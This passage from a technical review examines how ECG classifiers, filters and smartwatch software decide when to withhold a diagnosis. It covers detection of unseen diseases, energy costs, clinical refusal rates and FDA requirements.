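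Rejections increase much more on the outside datasets. A hospital in Georgia that had planned to review 15 of every 100 ECGs by hand would have had to review 38 or 39. Some of the extra rejections were justified, because the classifier made more mistakes there and the threshold withheld about two thirds of the misclassified recordings. But it also withheld 24.5% of the correctly classified recordings, compared with 12% in China. Even after these rejections, F1 on the accepted Georgia recordings was slightly lower than F1 in China without any rejection.

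The same threshold accepted about a third of the recordings with an unseen disease, or roughly 810 infarctions and 520 cases of hypertrophy. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but would also withhold more recordings with known diagnoses.

Any method that compares a score with a fixed threshold has this problem, including an upstream filter. Suppose a filter falsely rejects 10% of admissible recordings at the hospital where its developers set the threshold. In the bell-curve model, if different equipment at a second hospital raises every score by half a standard deviation, the filter falsely rejects 22% of admissible recordings there, and 39% if the shift is one standard deviation. A filter may be more vulnerable to such shifts than classifier-derived uncertainty, because it can respond to signal changes that don't affect the diagnosis.

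The type of recording can also shift the scores. Jabareen (2026), in *From clinic to couch*, trained classifiers on different mixtures of resting, long-term and home ECGs. Dropout uncertainty consistently increased on types of recording that were rare in training. A threshold chosen on hospital ECGs would therefore probably reject too many home recordings.

A hospital could reset the threshold by scoring its own unlabelled recordings and choosing the value that withholds 15% of them. This would limit the workload, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the original threshold had rejected more recordings because the hospital's devices were different or because more of its recordings were invalid. If more were invalid, the reset would let through recordings the threshold was meant to stop.

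Retraining is the more thorough remedy. Barandas and colleagues set aside a test set of outside recordings and added the rest to the ensemble's training data in batches of 400. With about 2,000 new recordings, the ensemble performed nearly as well as it did on the Chinese data. Its performance improved faster when they added the most uncertain recordings first than when they chose at random. A clinic could use its rejected recordings this way once an expert had labelled them, and a filter would need retraining on them as well.

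### Higher confidence on unseen heartbeats

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, applied the energy score with clipped activations to single-lead ECGs cut into 260-millisecond windows, long enough for a QRS complex but much shorter than a full heartbeat at rest. In each of three experiments, they withheld one or two types of beat from training and compared the score with softmax confidence.

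| Dataset | Withheld beats | AUC, softmax confidence | AUC, energy with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | Atrial premature beats, right bundle branch block | 0.704 | 0.973 |
| MIT-BIH | Left bundle branch block, premature ventricular beats | 0.718 | 0.849 |
| INCART | Atrial premature beats | 0.143 | 0.696 |

An AUC of 0.143 means that in 86% of pairs, the classifier was more confident about the unseen beat than about the known one. A likely reason is that an atrial premature beat comes early but usually has a normally shaped QRS complex. A 260-millisecond window doesn't show that the beat came early, so it would look like a normal beat, the most common type in the training data. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.857 on this task but make the score useless on the other two, and a developer who doesn't know which diseases are missing can't know when to reverse it.

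In the INCART experiment, the area under the precision-recall curve was 99.75%, close to perfect, even though the false positive rate was 100%. Precision here is the share of accepted beats that are known. It is very high for almost any detector because the test had 47,580 known beats and only 290 unseen ones.

| Rule | Known beats accepted | Unseen beats accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 47,580 | 290 | 99.39% |
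| Published detector, set to accept 95% of known beats | 45,201 | 290 | 99.36% |
| Perfect detector | 47,580 | 0 | 100% |

At the setting in the middle row, the detector withheld 2,379 known beats and no unseen beats, which is worse than having no detector. A detector that scored beats at random would have a precision-recall area of about 99.4%, so 99.75% is only a small improvement. The AUC of 0.696 is also misleading, because the bell-curve model predicts that a detector with this AUC would catch about 18% of the unseen beats at that setting, and this one caught none.

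The better results on MIT-BIH have weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues chose the clipping limit on test data that included the unseen beats. This choice may have mattered a good deal, because without clipping, the energy score had an AUC of only 0.543 on the second task. On the first task, 1,254 of the 1,331 unseen beats were right bundle branch block. This condition usually affects most of a patient's beats, and the test group had only ten half-hour recordings, so these beats may come from one or two people, and the detector may partly have recognised an unusual patient.

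### Filters and uncertainty on the same recordings

In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues compared filters against the classifier's own uncertainty on the same PTB-XL recordings, with the same four diseases withheld. This avoids the mixture of countries in the study by Barandas and colleagues. Ibrahim's group tried dropout with 10, 20 or 30 runs and ensembles of 3, 5 or 10 networks, and used the summed mutual information as the score. The table gives the best AUC of each method.

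| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Infarction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.779 | **0.766** | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.721 |
| Masked reconstruction | **0.811** | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.697 | **0.732** |
| Dropout | 0.694 | 0.683 | **0.740** | **0.706** | 0.706 |
| Ensemble | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.700 |

Deep SVDD led by at least 0.08 for hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, and dropout led by 0.075 for ST/T change. At a false rejection rate of 10%, the bell-curve model predicts that dropout would catch about 36% of the ST/T recordings and Deep SVDD about 25%. For infarction, masked reconstruction was only 0.009 behind dropout.

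The two kinds of score probably respond to different things. High voltage or a wide QRS complex can put a recording far from the training data without making the classifier uncertain about any of the remaining diagnoses. A recording with an ST/T change may have an ordinary-looking waveform but lie near the boundary between "normal" and "infarction", where the runs' predictions differ. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a similar explanation but say their experiments don't establish it.

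The selection process slightly favoured the filters. Ibrahim and colleagues chose each filter from 100 designs, but tried only 27 configurations of dropout (varying network width, number of runs and dropout rate) and nine of ensembles. This advantage can't explain gaps of 0.08, but it could matter for infarction.

They also simulated the complete system with added noise, using Deep SVDD as the filter. Each table cell gives the highest system accuracy, with the rejection rate that produced it in brackets.

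| Withheld disease | Filter and classifier | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | **65.0%** (22.0%) | 60.1% (28.5%) | 63.0% (26.5%) |
| Conduction disturbance | **65.1%** (28.0%) | 60.9% (35.0%) | 63.3% (37.0%) |
| ST/T change | 61.6% (29.5%) | **62.8%** (42.5%) | 62.4% (41.5%) |
| Infarction | **62.6%** (35.0%) | 62.5% (47.5%) | 61.6% (40.0%) |

The filter's lead over the ensemble is about two points for the first two diseases. For the others, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The thresholds for all three methods again came from the test data.

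The uncertainty methods withheld more recordings in every scenario, and system accuracy gives little credit for this. If the classifier would mislabel a readable recording of a known disease, accepting and withholding it both count as errors. Uncertainty scores are meant to find such recordings, but finding them doesn't improve system accuracy. If withholding a known case were penalised half as heavily as a wrong label, as in the dermatology study, these rejections would improve the score, and the ranking of the three methods could change. The published figures don't show how many of the rejected recordings the classifier would have mislabelled.

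The methods also differ in how well they classify. An ensemble averages several networks, which usually improves the predicted labels, while keeping dropout on during use can make them worse. The table therefore compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the quality of the rejections.

### When a filter uses less energy

The filter scores every recording, but the classifier runs only on those it accepts. If one filter score costs E_f, one classifier run costs E_c and the filter rejects a share r, the average energy per recording is

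E_filter = E_f + (1 − r) · E_c

Dropout with K runs has to finish all of them before it can reject anything, so its energy doesn't depend on the rejection rate:

E_uncertainty = K · E_c

An ensemble has the same formula, with K as the number of networks. The filter uses less energy when E_f + (1 − r) · E_c < K · E_c. Subtracting the classifier's share from both sides gives

E_f < (K − 1 + r) · E_c

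The filter can therefore cost almost as much as K − 1 classifier runs, plus a little more for the runs it avoids.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the energy used by single runs on a microcontroller and multiplied it by the number of runs. With the narrow classifier, one run uses 1.75 millijoules. The table shows the two parts of the filter system's total in millijoules per recording, calculated from the formula and rejection rates above.

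| Withheld disease | Filter | Classifier | Filter system, total | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 5.62 | 1.37 | 6.99 | 17.51 | 52.53 |
| Conduction disturbance | 5.50 | 1.26 | 6.76 | 17.51 | 52.53 |
| ST/T change | 4.20 | 1.23 | 5.43 | 8.76 | 52.53 |
| Infarction | 0.79 | 1.14 | 1.93 | 8.76 | 52.53 |

With one recording every ten seconds, dropout would draw about 5.3 milliwatts, more than five times the total power of the 1-milliwatt ECG patch that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. The ensembles would draw 0.9 to 1.8 milliwatts and the filter system 0.2 to 0.7. These figures exclude the sensor, the radio and the power needed to calculate the scores.

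Whether the filter saves energy depends on how many runs the ensemble needs. For hypertrophy, the filter uses 5.62 millijoules, and it would have to use less than 16.1 to beat an ensemble of ten. Against an ensemble of three, the limit would be 3.9 millijoules. The small ensemble would use 5.25 millijoules per recording and the filter system 6.99, although the small ensemble might reject less well.

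Ibrahim and colleagues did not test any method that estimates uncertainty from a single run. For such a method K is 1, so the filter would have to use less energy than r · E_c. For infarction, that limit is 0.61 millijoules, and the filter uses 0.79. The other three filters exceed their limits by far more. A single-run score would therefore have used less energy than the filter in every scenario with the narrow classifier. Entropy and energy scores need only one run, and in the study by Barandas and colleagues they performed nearly as well as 15 dropout runs, or better. Other researchers have implemented single-run methods on microcontrollers. The lack of a comparison with single-run methods is the main reason the results support filters over repeated runs but not over classifier-derived uncertainty in general.

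The filter's energy use compares better when the classifier is larger. One run of the full-width classifier uses 18.4 millijoules, while the whole filter system for infarction uses about 12.6, less than the classifier uses without rejection. For conduction disturbance and ST/T change, the filter system uses roughly as much energy as the classifier alone. On the ordinary processor, the full-width classifier with dropout takes 41 to 61 seconds to process ten seconds of ECG and the ensembles take 10 to 20 seconds, so neither can run in real time. The filter system takes at most 2.7 seconds. However, full width didn't consistently improve system accuracy, so a developer may have little reason to choose it.

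A built-in accelerator for neural networks reduces the difference in energy use between the filter and the uncertainty methods. With the narrow classifier, the filter system for hypertrophy uses an estimated 8.3 joules a day on the accelerator, compared with 11.1 for the ensemble, and the measurement ranges overlap. The accelerator also cuts the energy used by the best dropout design for ST/T change from 52.53 to 3.85 millijoules per score without lowering its AUC. When each score is limited to 10 millijoules on the accelerator, dropout has an average AUC of 0.703 and Deep SVDD 0.700.

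Rejections can cost energy too, for example if the device transmits each rejected recording to a clinic. If one transmission costs E_t and the uncertainty method rejects a share r_u, the condition becomes

E_f < (K − 1 + r) · E_c + (r_u − r) · E_t

This favours the filter at the accuracy peaks, where it rejects fewer recordings. With infarction withheld, and if each transmission uses 20 millijoules, transmissions would use 9.5 millijoules per recording with dropout and 7.0 with the filter system.

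### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors

A system may withhold a recording because the recording is unlike the training data, or because it is familiar but hard to classify. The ECG comparisons treat rejection as one task, but Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested the two cases separately on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity.

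Researchers trained a classifier to tell normal EEGs from abnormal ones on recordings from more than 2,300 people. They then created unfamiliar inputs by altering the test recordings to imitate technical faults, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped channels. Scores from the classifier, including softmax confidence and energy, mostly distinguished altered from unaltered recordings at near-chance level, with an AUC close to 0.5. The best detector was a separate generative model, trained without diagnostic labels. It converts each recording into what should be random noise and checks whether the result follows a bell curve. Its AUC was above 0.9 for most alterations.

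The plain likelihood from the same model was unreliable. When the researchers removed all fast activity from the signals, its AUC fell to 0.016, because the smoothed recordings almost always had a higher likelihood than the originals. Normalizing flows can fail in the same way on images.

Bomatter and Gouk then measured how using each score to reject recordings affected diagnostic accuracy. In the mixed test, half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Each cell gives the accuracy on accepted recordings, with the share accepted in brackets.

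| Rejection by | Unaltered recordings only | Half altered |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 80.5% (100%) | 67.5% (100%) |
| Generative detector | 80.8% (98.5%) | 80.7% (49.5%) |
| Softmax confidence | 83.8% (88.1%) | 69.3% (89.2%) |
| Both | 84.1% (86.9%) | 84.1% (43.7%) |

The generative detector removed nearly all the altered recordings but was little help in predicting which ordinary ones the classifier would get wrong. Softmax confidence helped predict those errors but removed few of the altered recordings. It was also unreliable at its highest values, where the classifier was less accurate.

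The ECG results are not as clearly divided. For unseen diseases, dropout and ensembles had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74, well above guessing. A disease changes the features that an ECG classifier uses, which may be why its outputs respond more to unseen diseases than outputs in the EEG study did to a wrong sampling rate. Feature distances were also poor at both tasks in the study by Barandas and colleagues. On recordings from the familiar source, the highest probability predicted errors best for every method, but on outside recordings, scores that measure disagreement between runs did better.

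Vranken and colleagues found that cardiologists agreed least on the ECGs with high uncertainty. Such a recording may be familiar to the model and still ambiguous. A second cardiologist's opinion on the same tracing may add little, and de Jong and colleagues suggest collecting another recording or more information about the patient instead. But a patient with a disease unfamiliar to the model may have a tracing that any cardiologist could read correctly.

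A system could use a filter for unfamiliar recordings and the classifier's uncertainty for difficult ones, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested them only as alternatives. Computing an entropy from the classifier's single run on each accepted recording would add almost no energy use. By the energy formula, a five-network ensemble behind the infarction filter would use 0.79 + 0.65 × 8.76 = 6.5 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.76 without the filter, because the ensemble would not run on the 35% of recordings that the filter withholds.

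## Clinical studies of ECG software that declines to classify

The evidence for upstream filters comes from stored recordings. None of the studies described so far put an unsupervised filter in front of a classifier in a clinic and followed the patients whose recordings it withheld. The nearest clinical evidence comes from smartwatches and handheld devices that record a single-lead ECG and check it for atrial fibrillation. Their software gives no rhythm label if the heart rate is outside set limits, the signal is too noisy, or the rhythm fits none of the known categories. Below, "refusal" means any such result.

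The manufacturers' rules differ from the detectors that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so these refusal rates don't predict how often a filter would withhold a recording. But the studies show which patients get no classification and who then reads their recordings.

### Four results from one smartwatch

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Apple to sell its ECG app without a prescription. The agency's decision summary, which the firm Innolitics has republished, lists the results the app can show after the wearer holds a finger on the watch for 30 seconds.

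| Result on the watch | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | Regular rhythm at 50–100 beats per minute, with fewer than four extra beats |
| Atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation at 50–120 beats per minute |
| Inconclusive | Any rate below 50 or above 120, a regular rhythm above 100, or any other rhythm |
| Inconclusive because of a poor reading | Noise, artefacts or poor signal quality |

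The first "inconclusive" message advises wearers to talk to a doctor if they get the result repeatedly or feel unwell. The second mentions only the poor reading. The messages can differ because the app has separate outputs for unlisted rhythms and unreadable signals, which a single anomaly score would mix together. If the software misclassifies an arrhythmia as noise, however, the wearer doesn't get the advice to see a doctor.

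The watch's output for "any other rhythm" is its closest equivalent to a detector of unfamiliar disease, and Apple's clinical study included a small test of it. Cardiologists judged that 13 of the participants with an app result had neither a plain sinus rhythm nor atrial fibrillation at a heart rate the app covers. Their rhythms could include frequent extra beats, a partial block between the upper and lower chambers, or very fast atrial fibrillation. The app gave no label to 7 of the 13, and labeled 4 as sinus rhythm and 2 as atrial fibrillation. Thirteen people are too few to estimate how often the app declines to label such rhythms, and the study excluded anyone with a pacemaker or a history of life-threatening rhythms.

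Software of this kind can also miss atrial flutter, a common arrhythmia in which the heart's upper chambers beat fast. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) cites a study in which automatic smartwatch readings detected only 25% of cases. The waves that identify flutter are often small in the one lead that a watch on the left wrist records.

### Refusal rates

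Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 studies in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* and estimated that smartwatch ECG software gives no label for 15% of recordings (95% confidence interval 11–20%), or 17% without one outlying study. The BASEL Wearable Study (*Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation*, 2023) compared five devices in 201 patients of a hospital cardiology service.

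| Device | Heart rates it can classify | Refusals in the pooled studies | Refusals in the BASEL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch | 50–150 | 20% | 18% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch | 50–120 | – | 17% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 50–100 | 16% | 24% |
| Fitbit Sense | – | – | 21% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | – | – | 26% |

In the pooled studies, the Apple Watch refused to classify recordings most often, even though it has the widest heart-rate range. This suggests that heart-rate limits don't cause most refusals. Iqhrammullah and colleagues suggest that the watch's algorithm may be more sensitive to muscle noise and movement. They also note that most studies didn't report which software version the watch was running, so version differences may partly explain the differences between brands.

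*Limited Progress in Smartwatch Accuracy for Atrial Fibrillation Detection Over Time*, a 2024 news report on a follow-up to the BASEL study, reports that the accuracy of the five devices did not improve over roughly two years despite frequent updates. The share of inconclusive recordings fell, but the change was not statistically significant. Stump and colleagues, whose group works at the same hospital, attribute the fall to better algorithms, but it could also be due to chance.

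Refusals are much rarer with a standard ECG. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* describes how software that interprets 12-lead recordings was tested in 11 general practices. The software produced a result on both test phones for 285 of 290 patients (98%). Both the software and the recording method differ from a smartwatch's, so this comparison can't show which explains the lower refusal rate.

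### Refusals that a different algorithm avoids

Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, recorded ECGs from 206 patients, using four devices on each. The patients were in hospital for heart procedures, such as ablation or pacemaker implantation. The manufacturers' algorithms gave no label for 133 of the 824 recordings (16%). The totals below combine the causes that cardiologists identified for each device. One recording can have several causes.

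| Possible cause | Share of the 133 refusals |
|---|---|
| Artefacts | 43% |
| Conduction delay (a wide QRS complex) | 28% |
| Extra beats | 24% |
| Pacing by an implanted device | 23% |
| Fast heart rate | 16% |
| Slow heart rate | 11% |

Noise is the largest single cause of refusals, and conduction delay and pacing together are at least as important as any other group. Both are features of the patient's heart that neither "sinus rhythm" nor "atrial fibrillation" describes. All four devices refused in only one case, although a permanent conduction delay would make every device refuse if it were the only cause. Refusals therefore depend heavily on the algorithm and on the particular 30 seconds of signal, so a second attempt or another device will often give a label.

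The researchers also ran the recordings through a network made by PulseAI, a company that employed some of the study's authors. The network was trained on more than a million ECGs, none of them from smart devices, and it left only 10 recordings (1.2%) without a label. Its specificity was 94% to 97%, depending on the device, compared with 77% to 83% for the manufacturers' algorithms. Its sensitivity was clearly higher only on the Fitbit.

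These comparisons count every refusal as an error, which favours an algorithm that rarely refuses. The PulseAI network also made mistakes that a refusal would have prevented. Its sensitivities imply that it failed to detect atrial fibrillation in about 28 of 240 recordings. It refused only 10 recordings in all, so it must have mislabelled at least 18 recordings with atrial fibrillation. The paper's summary figures don't show how many such errors the manufacturers' algorithms made.

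### Refusals in patients with atrial fibrillation

Refusals would do less harm if they were equally common in sick and healthy people. Three studies report enough detail to check whether they are. Hugo-Pierre Racine's team in Quebec recorded 734 consecutive hospital patients with an Apple Watch just before a 12-lead ECG (reported by HealthDay, 2022). *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (Lambert, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a watch made by Masimo, which employs some of the authors. The third is Apple's own study for the FDA.

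| Study | Refusals in atrial fibrillation | Refusals in sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's study (Innolitics) | 37 of 277 (13%) | 24 of 263 (9%) |
| Quebec hospital patients (HealthDay) | 41 of 187 (22%) | 95 of 539 (18%) |
| Masimo watch (Lambert and colleagues) | 16 of 165 (10%) | 1 of 169 (0.6%) |

The first group in the Quebec row includes 33 patients with atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia. In all three studies, patients with the disease were more likely than those without it to go unlabeled. The gaps in the first two rows are small. By a standard test, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about 12% and 19% of the time. The Masimo gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

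The Masimo row also leaves out 14 participants with heart rates outside the watch's limits and 6 with noisy signals. Lambert and colleagues compare their 5% inconclusive rate with 12.2% to 19.7% for similar watches, but the 12.2% matches Apple's total, which includes noise and heart-rate refusals. Adding the 20 omitted participants to the 17 in the table gives 37 of 356, or about 10%, which reduces the advantage over Apple's watch from about 7 percentage points to about 2.

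Heart-rate limits are one reason refusals can correlate with disease, because atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in London of patients who had a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The researchers asked 85 of the participants to record an ECG with an Apple Watch every day for a year, and whenever they had symptoms. Participants could send recordings to the research team, and two heart rhythm specialists reviewed the first 1,093 submissions without seeing the watch's label.

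The watch did not classify 342 of the recordings (31%), and the specialists found atrial fibrillation in 52% of these. The watch had marked 119 of the 342 "high heart rate". Of those, 68 (57%) showed atrial fibrillation and another 7 showed atrial tachycardia.

The 52% shows that a refusal is no evidence of a healthy heart in patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation. It doesn't prove that the watch refuses to classify atrial fibrillation more often than other rhythms. Participants chose which recordings to send and favoured those labelled "atrial fibrillation", "high heart rate" or "inconclusive". Among the recordings that the watch did classify, about 63% showed atrial fibrillation, a higher share than among those it refused.

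The trial's complete data do not depend on which recordings participants sent, and they show that the watch withheld a label much more often when participants reported symptoms. Participants marked 825 recordings with a symptom, and the watch gave no label to 281 of them (34%). The published counts imply about 20,000 recordings in all, of which about 2,700 had no label, so the refusal rate for recordings without a symptom was about 12%. The symptom was a rapid heartbeat in 677 of the 825, so the heart-rate limit probably explains much of the difference.

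Some patient groups get inconclusive results more often than others. In Lambert and colleagues' study, the 17 people with an inconclusive result had a mean age of 73, compared with 56 for the rest. Age may not be the cause, since 16 of the 17 had atrial fibrillation and most patients with that condition were old. Stump and colleagues report that patients with inconclusive recordings tend to have more existing ECG abnormalities, including low voltage, conduction delay and two or more extra beats.

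### Accuracy with refusals left out

A study can calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, from the labelled recordings alone or from all recordings. The two are related by

sensitivity on all recordings = sensitivity on labelled recordings × (1 − r)

where r is the refusal rate among patients with the disease. In the Quebec study, the watch labelled 146 of the 187 patients with atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm and got 129 right, a sensitivity of 88%. With r = 0.22, the sensitivity on all recordings is 0.88 × 0.78 = 69%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, falls in the same way from 98% to 81%.

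| Study | Sensitivity, labelled recordings only | Sensitivity, refusals counted as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's study (Innolitics) | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Quebec hospital patients (HealthDay) | 88% | 69% |
| Masimo watch (Lambert and colleagues) | 99.3% | 89.7% |

The same calculation for the recordings the London participants sent in gives a sensitivity of about 70%, although the watch was right about 96% of the time when it reported atrial fibrillation. That estimate again depends on which recordings people chose to send.

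The first column leaves out people without a label, and the second counts them as if the watch had told them they were healthy, so neither describes what happens to patients. Of the 187 Quebec patients, 129 got the right label, 17 got a false "sinus rhythm" and 41 got no label. A false "sinus rhythm" could wrongly reassure a patient, while a missing label is a reason to try again or ask a doctor. The outcome for the 41 therefore depends on whether they did so and on who read the recording.

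How studies count refusals also affects comparisons between them. In the analysis by Iqhrammullah and colleagues, studies from 2023 onwards had lower sensitivity than earlier ones (77% compared with 88%) and much lower specificity (78% compared with 96%). In their discussion, they report the opposite and credit newer technology with higher accuracy. The drop is more likely to come from some recent studies counting refusals as errors, as the BASEL study appears to have done, than from watches getting worse. Specificities in that study were only 69% to 79%. If the 18 studies didn't all count refusals the same way, the pooled sensitivity of 86% combines two different measures.

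Studies of filters should likewise report the rejection rate for each disease alongside the accuracy on accepted recordings.

### Who reads a refused recording

Specialists can read most of the recordings that the software refuses to classify. Stump and colleagues put the share at 95% for the BASEL study. That study's abstract reports 955 of 969 inconclusive tracings (99%), but this can't be right as worded. Testing 201 patients on five devices gives 1,005 recordings, and at the published refusal rates only about 213 of them were inconclusive, so the 969 must include recordings that the software did classify.

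Experts cannot read some recordings either, and these may also be linked to disease. In Apple's study, cardiologists who read the watch tracings found 24 of 267 tracings from patients with atrial fibrillation unreadable (9%), compared with 10 of 261 from people in sinus rhythm (4%). They never confused the two rhythms in the tracings they could read. Across the studies that Iqhrammullah and colleagues pooled, 3% to 5% of recordings were difficult or impossible to read by eye.

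Most people would take their recording to a family doctor rather than a panel of cardiologists. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026) asked 196 primary care physicians in Israel to read 40 Apple Watch tracings. The physicians recognised 74% of the tracings with atrial fibrillation and had a specificity of 85%. Frequent practice with single-lead tracings improved their results, but confidence and years of experience did not.

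The watch's label strongly influenced the physicians' readings. Each tracing came with the automatic interpretation, and half of these were wrong by design. A wrong label multiplied the odds of misreading atrial fibrillation by about 32 and of misreading sinus rhythm by about 16. This supports withholding doubtful labels, since a physician who sees no label can't be misled by it. But Avidan and colleagues included only tracings that the watch had labelled, so the study didn't measure how well physicians read refused recordings. Those may be harder to read, because artefacts and extra beats, two common causes of refusals, also made the physicians' errors more likely.

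The table uses the Quebec figures to estimate roughly how much it matters who reads the 41 refused recordings. The reader's sensitivity is taken to be either what Avidan and colleagues found for primary care physicians or the 96% that Iqhrammullah and colleagues found for manual reading by trained staff.

| Who reads the 41 refused recordings | Patients recognised, out of 187 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 129 (69%) |
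| Primary care physician | 159 (85%) |
| Trained ECG reader | 168 (90%) |

The last two rows are probably optimistic, because both sensitivities come mostly from easier recordings. Even if someone read every refused recording correctly, the total would reach only 170, because nobody would review the 17 recordings that the software wrongly labelled "sinus rhythm".

### Repeats, workload and delay

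Many people repeat a refused recording before asking anyone about it. In the London trial, participants made another recording on the same day after 89% of refusals, and 69% of those repeats received a label. If both rates apply to every refusal, about 39% of refusals had no label by the end of the day. However, if an arrhythmia lasting a few minutes caused the refusal, a later recording may be correctly labelled "sinus rhythm" and the arrhythmia missed.

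Over a year, the software declined to classify about 2,700 recordings from the 85 participants, or about 31 each. After same-day repeats, roughly 12 each would remain. The research team reviewed far fewer, because participants sent in a median of only 1.9% of their recordings, and 24 sent none. Ahluwalia and colleagues describe the review time as short. The smartwatch group had 20 conventional Holter recordings (a day or more of continuous ECG), compared with 38 in the other group.

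A filter on a continuous monitor would create far more work. At the rejection rates in Ibrahim and colleagues' simulation, one patient would produce about as many rejections in a day as the 85 London participants produced in a year.

For delay, the trial gives only the team's expectation that it would review recordings within 72 hours. Recordings that arrived outside working hours waited for the next working period. Such a delay may be acceptable for a known, stable arrhythmia, but it would be too slow for an infarction. Participants confirmed in writing that the study did not replace their usual care. Ahluwalia and colleagues write that nobody has yet defined who is accountable for responding when a device detects an arrhythmia.

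The University of Basel has set up a review service for such recordings. Patients upload a tracing from an approved device to the Basel Wearable Clinic, and an arrhythmia specialist sends back a report with recommendations. Stump and colleagues describe a patient whose heart raced at 248 beats per minute for 15 minutes, well above the device's limit for automatic analysis. The specialist could read the tracing and arranged an invasive test of the heart's electrical system without further appointments. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Stump and colleagues note that health systems still need a way to pay for such readings.

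### Anomaly detection in an emergency department

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining Enhances Long-tail ECG Diagnosis*, used anomaly detection to prepare a network for diagnosis rather than to filter recordings, and tested the approach in a hospital. The network first trained on normal ECGs, learning to restore hidden stretches of the signal and to predict details such as the patient's age and heart rate. The researchers then added a classifier and trained the whole network to recognise 116 ECG types. Their collection held more than a million recordings from Shanghai, but some types appeared only a handful of times.

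The pretraining helped most with rare types. On a test set of 386 recordings with the 43 rarest types, it raised the AUC from 0.858 to 0.947. For common types, it raised the AUC from 0.940 to 0.969.

From May to July 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested the system on ECGs from the emergency department of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. At least three cardiologists read each recording under different conditions, and a more senior cardiologist decided the correct diagnosis. The cardiologist assisted by the system saw the network's five most likely ECG types for each recording.

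| Reader | Key diseases identified | Sensitivity, common types | Sensitivity, rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist working as fast as possible | 67.7% | 62.6% | 34.7% |
| Cardiologist without a time limit | 77.3% | 74.7% | 46.9% |
| Network alone | 81.9% | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| Cardiologist with the network's suggestions | 84.0% | 82.0% | 71.4% |

The suggestions also saved 36 seconds per recording on average. For rare types, the assisted cardiologist did better than either the network or a cardiologist alone, which suggests that they made different mistakes. But the test may have included few rare findings. All four sensitivities in that column are exact fractions of 49, which suggests 49 findings or a small multiple of that. Each condition used different cardiologists, so differences in skill could explain part of the gain. The study measured the quality of the readings, not patient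 outcomes.

This approach trains the network on more diseases so that fewer are unfamiliar, while a filter tries to catch those that remain. The two could be combined, because the Shanghai network cannot withhold an answer. If a patient had a disease outside its 116 types, the cardiologist would still see five wrong suggestions.

*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) describes a system that also works without a filter. The software analysed recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore a monitor for two weeks on average, and picked out episodes for a doctor to confirm. It missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for human technicians, but raised more false alarms (12 per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5). The cardiologists who set the reference diagnosis reviewed only episodes that the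 software or the technicians had identified, so these figures exclude any arrhythmia that both missed. In such a system, nobody sees the signal outside the episodes that the software picks out, so a disease it doesn't recognise is especially easy to miss.

### What the FDA requires

The agency's decision on the Apple app created a new category of medical device, which it wrote into federal regulations in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022). The category covers software that people can use without a prescription to record an ECG and look for arrhythmias. Manufacturers have to meet several conditions that bear on refusals:

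- Clinical tests must show that the device can record an ECG of sufficient quality.
- The manufacturer must report the algorithm's sensitivity, and either its specificity or the share of its positive results that are correct.
- Tests with users must show that they understand the results and know when to seek medical care.
- The label must describe situations in which the device may not perform as expected.

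The regulation sets no maximum refusal rate and doesn't specify whether sensitivity should include refusals. Apple's study plan set a sensitivity goal of 90%, counting only recordings that the app could classify, and the app reached 98.3%. With refusals counted as misses, sensitivity was 85.2%, and even the upper end of its confidence interval (89.2%) was below the goal. The agency's summary gives both figures and reports that about one reading in eight was inconclusive. The agency still concluded that the app's probable benefits outweigh its risks, partly because a doctor can look at the recorded tracing later.

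The first risk on the agency's list is a poor signal that leads to a missed arrhythmia. The list doesn't include diseases that the software was never designed to recognise. Instead, the label warns that the app has been evaluated only for atrial fibrillation and normal sinus rhythm, can't detect heart attacks, and should not be relied on by people with other known arrhythmias. This warning can help people who already know their diagnosis, but it does little for those with an undiagnosed disease, whom an upstream filter is supposed to protect.

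The regulation also states that devices in this category are not intended to provide a diagnosis. A hospital classifier that reports infarction or hypertrophy would therefore fall outside the category, with or without a filter in front of it.
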